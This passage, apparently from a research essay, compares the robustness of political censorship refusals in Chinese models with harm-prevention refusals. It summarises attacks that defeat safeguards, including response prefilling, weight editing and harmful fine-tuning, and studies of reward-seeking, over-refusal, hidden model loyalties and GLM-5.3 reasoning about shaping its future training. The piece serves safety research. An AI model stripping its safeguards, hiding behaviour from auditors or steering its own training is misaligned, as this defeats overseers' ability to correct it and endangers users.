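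Alibaba's Qwen3Guard seems to apply its political label more broadly than the label's definition, which covers the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about governments, historical events or public figures. Many Western companies would also restrict that. *TWGuard* (2026), a paper on a rival classifier built for Taiwan, examined 21 harmless Taiwanese prompts that Qwen3Guard had flagged and found that 18 were about politics. Many of those were general discussion of public figures. The sample is small, and the test used a strict setting that counts controversial prompts as unsafe, but general discussion of public figures still falls outside the definition.

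Alibaba also built a private Chinese test with 1,412 political prompts, of which it considers 862 harmful. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6 on the strict setting, while six American classifiers scored between 5.7 and 19.8. The American developers apparently don't count most of the prompts Alibaba considers harmful as harmful. Poor Chinese can't be the whole reason for the low scores, since one of the six, WildGuard, scored 82.0 on a Chinese translation of a general safety test.

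A classifier that flagged every prompt in the political test would score about 76:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.61\times 1}{0.61+1}\approx 0.76$$

Here 0.61 is the share of prompts that Alibaba labels harmful, and 1 means that the classifier catches all of them. Qwen3Guard does better than this, so it has learned to separate permitted political prompts from forbidden ones rather than flag the whole subject. Without seeing the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether it divides them by falsehood, criticism of the Party or something else.

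### A reward that discourages refusing

Alibaba then used the classifier to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning. It tried two rewards. One gave a point for any safe reply and nothing otherwise. The other also used a helpfulness score, $h$, and penalised refusals:

$$
r=\begin{cases}
\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reply is unsafe}\\
\min(-5,\,h) & \text{if it is a refusal}\\
h & \text{otherwise}
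\end{cases}
$$

The formula has no separate term for politics. An unsafe political reply would receive the same penalty as instructions for a weapon. These are the results for Qwen3-4B when it answered without written reasoning, as scored by WildGuard:

| Training | Replies judged safe | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Rewarded for safety alone | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness, with refusals penalised | 98.1% | 5.3% |

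When trained only for safety, the model learned to refuse almost everything. With the second reward, it mostly gave safe replies that weren't refusals, such as warnings or harmless advice. A larger Qwen model, which was a stricter judge, rated 86.5% of those replies safe, compared with 47.5% of the original model's.

Under the second reward, a frank political answer that the classifier labels unsafe would score −10 or less, and a refusal would score −5 or less. A state-aligned answer would pass as safe and receive its full helpfulness score, which would probably be much higher. Training with this reward would therefore push a model away from political refusals and towards state-aligned answers, even if nobody wrote a rule requiring them.

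Alibaba published the formula in October 2025, which fits the timing of Qwen models' apparent shift from refusals to official answers in Frank's tests. But the published experiment used only prompts from a collection of harmful requests, and Alibaba hasn't said that it trained its main models this way. It is documented that one classifier covers both subjects and that Alibaba has used its output as a reward, but it is only an inference that this reward shaped the political behaviour of any Qwen model people use.

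### Forbidden topics and forbidden purposes

If one reward can train both kinds of refusal, any difference in robustness has to come from something else, such as the number of training examples or the rule used to label them. The rule is a promising explanation. Applying a safety rule usually requires judging the user's purpose, because a student and an attacker may need the same chemical information, while a political rule can forbid a topic regardless of purpose.

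An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose a refusal scores 0, a useful answer scores +1, and a harmful answer scores −5. The model doesn't literally do this sum, but training favours whichever behaviour scores better on average. If a request appears to have a 30% chance of leading to harm, the average score for answering is

$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-5)=-0.8$$

and the model learns to refuse. If a disguise lowers the apparent chance to 10%, answering is worth +0.4 and the model answers. The switch happens at one in six, or about 17%. An attacker doesn't have to make the request look innocent, only innocent enough.

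Now suppose that *any* answer on a forbidden topic scores −5. A user who claims to be a historian, a novelist or a police officer is still asking about the topic, so the claim changes nothing:

| Rule | Request | Chance of breaking the rule | Value of answering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Put plainly | 30% | −0.8 | Refuses |
| Purpose | Purpose disguised | 10% | +0.4 | Answers |
| Topic | Put plainly | 100% | −5 | Refuses |
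| Topic | Purpose disguised | 100% | −5 | Refuses |
| Topic | Topic disguised | 10% | +0.4 | Answers |

The last row shows the limit of the argument. Rewording can hide the topic as well as the purpose, for example by replacing a name with a roundabout description. Once the topic looks unlikely to be forbidden, the same arithmetic applies and the model answers.

Users may find it harder to hide a forbidden topic than a harmful purpose, because the answer has to contain the topic. An accurate account of the Tiananmen killings is recognisable however the user phrased the question, so a reward model that scores the reply can penalise it. But an explanation of a chemical reaction can be identical whether a student or an attacker asked for it.

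No developer has published a reward that works like the topic rule in this example, and nobody has measured whether such a rule makes refusals harder to get past. The evidence for such a rule comes from cases where the subject seems to have mattered more than the user's purpose, such as DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about the Great Wall.

R1 was willing to summarise and translate censored articles, so the topic alone didn't trigger its restrictions. China's test rules also limit refusals, so a developer can't simply make a model refuse every political question. Most likely, models refuse almost everything on a few topics, while their refusals on the rest depend on what the user asks. Qwen3-8B seems to fit this pattern, since Tiananmen was the only subject it consistently refused in Frank's tests.

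Safety rules also mix restrictions on topic with restrictions on purpose. Alibaba paired unsafe prompts with similar safe ones to stop its classifier from reacting to irrelevant words. Its published example pairs a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, which differ in topic rather than purpose. Western companies can also have their models refuse a whole topic if it has few innocent uses, as they may have done with dangerous pathogens. If refusing a whole topic does make refusals more robust, the advantage isn't unique to censorship, and it would apply far more to questions about Tiananmen than to the wide range of political requests that Chinese models also refuse.

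## Which dispositions training can fix deeply

A topic-wide ban is one possible reason for a refusal to last. Several other theories of why some dispositions (a model's settled tendencies) survive attack and retraining differ on whether political or harm-prevention refusals should be more robust.

### One narrow rule or many reasons

A model may learn to refuse a specific topic more firmly than it learns to make a broad judgement. Every training example about Tiananmen teaches it to withhold an answer, while examples about chemistry teach it to answer or refuse depending on the user's purpose. If this theory is right, refusals on a few banned subjects should be more robust than refusals about weapons or malware, but vaguer political restrictions should not be.

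Brown and Young (2026) provide some distant support in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training pipelines, then tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features largely determined how the agents behaved there. The name of a banned event is a very salient feature of a question. But a feature that guides behaviour in new settings isn't necessarily hard to train away, and Brown and Young weren't studying refusals.

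In Chinese models, narrow restrictions have been easy to install and often easy to remove. A small Qwen model learned from ten examples to censor most questions about Taiwan, and one of Frank's edits cut Qwen3-8B's refusals about Tiananmen from about 100% to zero. The best evidence that such restrictions can be hard to remove is the hobbyist retraining of Qwen3.8, which failed on Tiananmen and Falun Gong but used only 18 questions. So models seem to learn narrow triggers quickly, but not necessarily firmly.

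The researcher behind *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model* has a theory that points the other way. A model might refuse to help with a poisoning because its developer trained it to refuse such requests, but also because the developer trained it to be "nice" in general. If each of these reasons is enough to produce a refusal, an attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose an edit has a 90% chance of disabling each of $n$ independent reasons. The chance that it removes the refusal is

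$$0.9^n$$

which is 90% for a single added rule, 59% for five reasons and 35% for ten. On this theory, safety refusals should outlast a political rule that a developer added for a regulator.

The researcher's edits to Kimi K2.5 fit this, since they removed pro-government bias in English much more easily than safety refusals. The researcher also notes that the largest models processed with Heretic, an automated tool for removing refusals, still seem to refuse about 30 requests in 100. However, those models are harder to edit because they divide their work among many specialised parts, so the remaining refusals don't necessarily have many sources.

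Some evidence also suggests that broad training lasts. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment on GPT-OSS-20B with their own data. The model improved in subject areas it hadn't trained on and better resisted prompts meant to push it into a harmful persona. Results on other models were much weaker, which they attribute to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve. Showing that breadth made the difference would require training a narrow rule equally hard and attacking both.

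The weakest part of the overlapping-reasons theory is its assumption that the reasons are independent. Experiments on the internal signals suggest that different kinds of refusal share a core. If every reason to refuse has to act through that core, an edit that disables it defeats all of them, however many there are.

Under the narrow-trigger theory, a rule such as "never discuss Tiananmen" should last because it is narrow and consistently trained, but under the overlapping-reasons theory it should be easy to remove because it is a single added rule.

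Perhaps each theory is right about a different kind of attack. A user who rewords a question about Tiananmen still has to ask about Tiananmen, and that topic still triggers the refusal. Someone editing the weights only has to find that one trigger. To test this, researchers could train the same model to refuse questions about an invented historical event and requests that are harmful for a variety of reasons. Once the model refused both equally often when asked plainly, they would attack both refusals in the same ways.

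| Attack | Narrow triggers last longer | Overlapping reasons last longer | It depends on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Topic ban survives better | Harm rule survives better | Topic ban survives better |
| Editing or retraining | Topic ban survives better | Harm rule survives better | Harm rule survives better |

Existing results don't show whether refusals are harder to break when they cover a narrow subject or when there are many reasons for them. UK AISI took 30 times longer to break refusals about biological misuse than refusals about other harms, but dangerous pathogens are a narrow subject with many reasons to refuse, so both theories predict that result. A better test would vary narrowness and the number of reasons separately, for example by adding a narrow refusal with several reasons behind it to the experiment.

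### The first words of a reply

Another theory is that most refusals are shallow because training changes little beyond the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) propose it in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a study of early models from Meta and Google. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

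They then took versions of these models without safety training and forced their replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma. Models learn from ordinary writing that text starting with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore succeed by making the opening apology more likely and changing almost nothing else.

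Qi and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without safety training, token by token, as both read the same harmful answer. The two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. The usual training methods make this pattern likely. People who write example replies don't write ones that start explaining how to commit a burglary and then switch to a refusal. During reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalise what would come next.

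An attacker who controls the opening can exploit this. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of a harmful answer's first words, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. Retraining works on the same weakness. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured its harmful answers after every second update to its weights:

| Updates | Harmful answers |
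|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

The updates changed the model's first few words the most. The model stopped refusing within six updates despite any general niceness Meta had trained into it, which also counts somewhat against the overlapping-reasons theory.

If shallowness is the main problem, political and safety refusals should be equally weak, because both usually begin with a stock phrase. The results on DeepSeek's models are consistent with this. Attacks that controlled the start of the reply got V4-Pro to answer nearly every request about weapons and cyberattacks, and R1 to answer nearly every political question, although the two results come from different models and different attacks.

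Later work suggests that refusals are shallow because of particular training methods, not because of a permanent limit. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and it often resisted common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. Training in stages produced about three times as much total suppression as a standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where a shallow refusal would have faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The model trained in stages also held up better when attackers wrote the start of its replies.

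*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still detect harm far into a harmful reply that they are writing. The signal of harm was hard to read from the words the model had just written, but became clear when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So the model has the information it needs to stop, but doesn't usually act on it. This isn't specific to harm, and a censor could use the same methods to make political refusals deeper.

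Companies can also protect the start of a model's reply without retraining the model. In 2024, Anthropic let customers write the start of Claude's replies. According to *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model*, it removed this option starting with version 4.6, and the researcher assumes that attacks using it had become too effective. Removing the option only helps a company that keeps its weights private. A service filter can also look like a deep refusal when it withdraws a reply halfway through, as DeepSeek's does.

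### What retraining brings back

Refusals may also be fragile because post-training is so small compared with what came before it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treated a model as a way of compressing its training data. When new training disturbs the model, it gives up more of its fit to a small dataset than to a large one. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further:

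$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta_i$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta_i$ is how far the model's behaviour drifts from it. If the original training text is 10,000 times larger than the post-training data, a disturbance moves the model 10,000 times further from the post-training data than from the original text. The model therefore tends to return to how it behaved before it learned to refuse.

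Ji and colleagues trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. This reversal was stronger in larger Qwen models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of another model pretrained on more text. These results suggest that adding more examples of a refusal may not be enough to make it last.

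The theory's prediction for politics depends on the language. English text about Chinese politics is mostly frank, so a model that loses its political refusals in English should start answering frankly. Chinese text contains much more of the official account, so the same model might return to state-aligned answers in Chinese. Kimi's bias fit this pattern and was much harder to remove in Chinese. In both languages, the pretraining text contains plenty of dangerous information and few refusals to provide it. Ji and colleagues' theory therefore gives no reason to expect political *refusals* to be more robust than safety refusals, but it does give reason to expect official answers in Chinese to be.

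The evidence for the theory is uneven. In one set of tests, Ji and colleagues compared how hard it was to train a model towards its later behaviour and back towards its earlier behaviour. Training it back was always easier, but sometimes only slightly. For Llama2-13B on safety data, the training loss was 0.2419 going back and 0.2439 going forward. The researchers also didn't follow a model through its whole development.

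The premise that post-training is tiny may also be out of date. In a December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) said that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining, on balance. But the theory concerns the amount of data, and much of that computing power goes into generating practice replies. Most of the new training also seems to teach tool use and task completion, so the part that teaches refusals could still be very small.

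### Knowledge that was never there

All of these theories assume that the model has knowledge to withhold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when it doesn't by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, after removing documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the bulk text. They tested the models with questions about relatively harmless biology as a proxy for the dangerous kind.

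Researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, but after 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of it, the models still lacked much of that knowledge. Earlier safeguards added in post-training had consistently failed within several hundred updates. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one of the best of those safeguards, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the missing biology. Filtering did not reduce the models' general ability.

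This is the most convincing demonstration that a restriction can last. A state could in principle have developers remove every account of the Tiananmen killings in the same way. Chinese developers don't seem to have done this, since censored models still contain a lot of information about banned subjects.

Keeping a model ignorant would probably also work better for dangerous biology than it did for official history. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing information if it appeared in the prompt. Their other defences sometimes prevented this, but nothing they tried held up against retraining combined with a prompt that supplied the information. For a banned event, anyone can find that information with a web search. Retraining would also be cheap, since newspapers and encyclopaedias already contain the training text. The biology questions and documents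 O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would need experts willing to write it.

Filtering also can't teach a model to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text with toxic and harmful material removed, and found that these weren't consistently harder to retrain. They suspect that filtering works for specific facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply. A model may even need to read about harmful behaviour to recognise and resist it. If they are right, a developer could use filtering to keep a model from learning how to make a virus more dangerous or what happened in June 1989, but not to remove its willingness to help with harassment or with organising a petition.

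### Giving the approved answer

A model that recites the official account might be harder to change than one that refuses, because a refusal depends heavily on how the reply begins, while an official answer involves every sentence. Without the refusal, the model can say whatever it would have said otherwise, but removing one official claim may just leave another. If so, censorship should become more durable as developers replace refusals with state-aligned answers. Safety training should likewise hold up better when the model responds with harmless advice instead of "I can't help with that".

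Most of the evidence suggests that official answers are no harder to remove than refusals. An attack that made R1 reason first got past its stock statements praising China, and a much newer Qwen model became more truthful after reading 16 unrelated questions and answers. When researchers trained a small model to censor the topic of Taiwan, it learned a fixed refusal more readily than official statements. Official answers are harder to notice, which might explain why people think they are harder to remove. The exception is Chinese, where the original training text may support the official answers.

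O'Brien and colleagues found by accident that implanting a false account can be difficult. They had a Claude model rewrite their biology documents with subtle and blatant errors, then mixed the results into the last part of a model's original training. This worked no better than leaving the documents out, and it often raised the model's scores on the questions. They suspect that documents rewritten one at a time didn't add up to a coherent false belief. Thousands of Chinese state media articles repeat the same account, so a government might succeed in implanting it.

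A related question is why official answers would spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at several AI companies and safety organisations, introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to set out the basic idea that a pattern of reasoning spreads if it tends to occur with high reward.

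How common the pattern is beforehand also matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a "rich-get-richer" effect. Suppose a model writes 16 replies to each question, as R1 did, and that before training it gives the official account 20% of the time and refuses 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 16 replies shows each behaviour is

$$1-0.8^{16}\approx 97\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.99^{16}\approx 15\%$$

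Training can only reward what the model writes, so it would reinforce the official account on almost every question and the refusal on about one in seven. Even if both earned the same reward, training would reinforce the official account more often. This could help explain state-aligned answers in Chinese, where the training data contains so many of them. But it explains how a trait becomes common, and a common trait can still be easy to remove.

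*Physics of RL* also proposes that more varied training makes a model more likely to become a reward-seeker, a model that works out what will earn reward and does it. In the toy model, with enough variety, this reasoning came to dominate even when it started out rare. A reward-seeking model might refuse questions about both Tiananmen and nerve agents for the same reason, that its grader would approve. Both refusals could then weaken if the model came to believe that nobody was grading it or that the grader wanted something else.

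It isn't clear that models generally become like this. An earlier experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that some versions of an OpenAI model sided more with their grader as training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it.

### Can harm prevention copy censorship?

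If a government can make censorship last, there is some reason to think developers could make harm prevention last in the same way. The same post-training can install both kinds of refusal, and one of Alibaba's classifiers judges both. By this reasoning, a robust political refusal would show that the methods work and that developers lacked only the right priorities. Companies could then apply to weapons the monthly question banks and repeated official testing that China applies to politics.

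Political refusals haven't proved robust enough to copy. Rewording prompts and editing or retraining the model have all defeated them, and the deepest theories of why refusals fail apply to them just as much. Some of the refusals that users attribute to the model also come from a filter on the company's website. Other companies can copy such a filter, and the leading ones have, but it doesn't protect a model that anyone can download.

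Even if a censor built a lasting refusal, the same method would be harder to apply to harm. A censor can list events and names, and can tolerate a model that refuses some harmless questions about them. A developer who wants to prevent cyberattacks has to let programmers find and fix the same weaknesses that attackers use. Refusing every question about computer security would be robust, but few people would want a model that did so. O'Brien and colleagues note that drawing a line between harmful and harmless requests usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit, and they avoided the problem by using an existing set of questions.

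This objection is weaker for subjects with few innocent uses, such as dangerous pathogens. Companies already guard these subjects better than others, but they learned to do so without help from censorship.

For now, safety researchers may be the ones with a durable method to offer state censors, rather than the reverse. In these experiments, leaving knowledge out of a model has lasted longer than any refusal, and that method came from research on preventing harm. It suits scarce, dangerous technical knowledge much better than well-documented history.

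### Loyalties that users can't see

This is also worrying, because a method that makes a disposition hard to remove works whatever the disposition is. A developer, or a government that controls one, could use it to make a model favour a country, a party or a company. Users can see a refusal and may recognise propaganda, but they would have much more trouble noticing that a model wrote slightly weaker code for some customers, as Hirundo reported of a Qwen model.

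Auditors of Chinese models know roughly which subjects the censors care about, but they would have no such guide when looking for a secret loyalty. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, cite recent tests in which the automated auditing systems that developers use largely failed against models that researchers had trained to hide their behaviour. They trained a small Claude model to look for hidden behaviour, and it did about as well as a much larger one. Detection is therefore improving, but Rosu and Wang planted the behaviours themselves and knew what there was to find.

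A model might also help preserve its own dispositions. Højmark and Newman (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that this Chinese model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might affect its later training. It sometimes considered what kind of agent it wanted to become. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that it was protecting goals its developer intended. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could protect unintended goals. It could also protect a loyalty that the developer intended but the user didn't know about.
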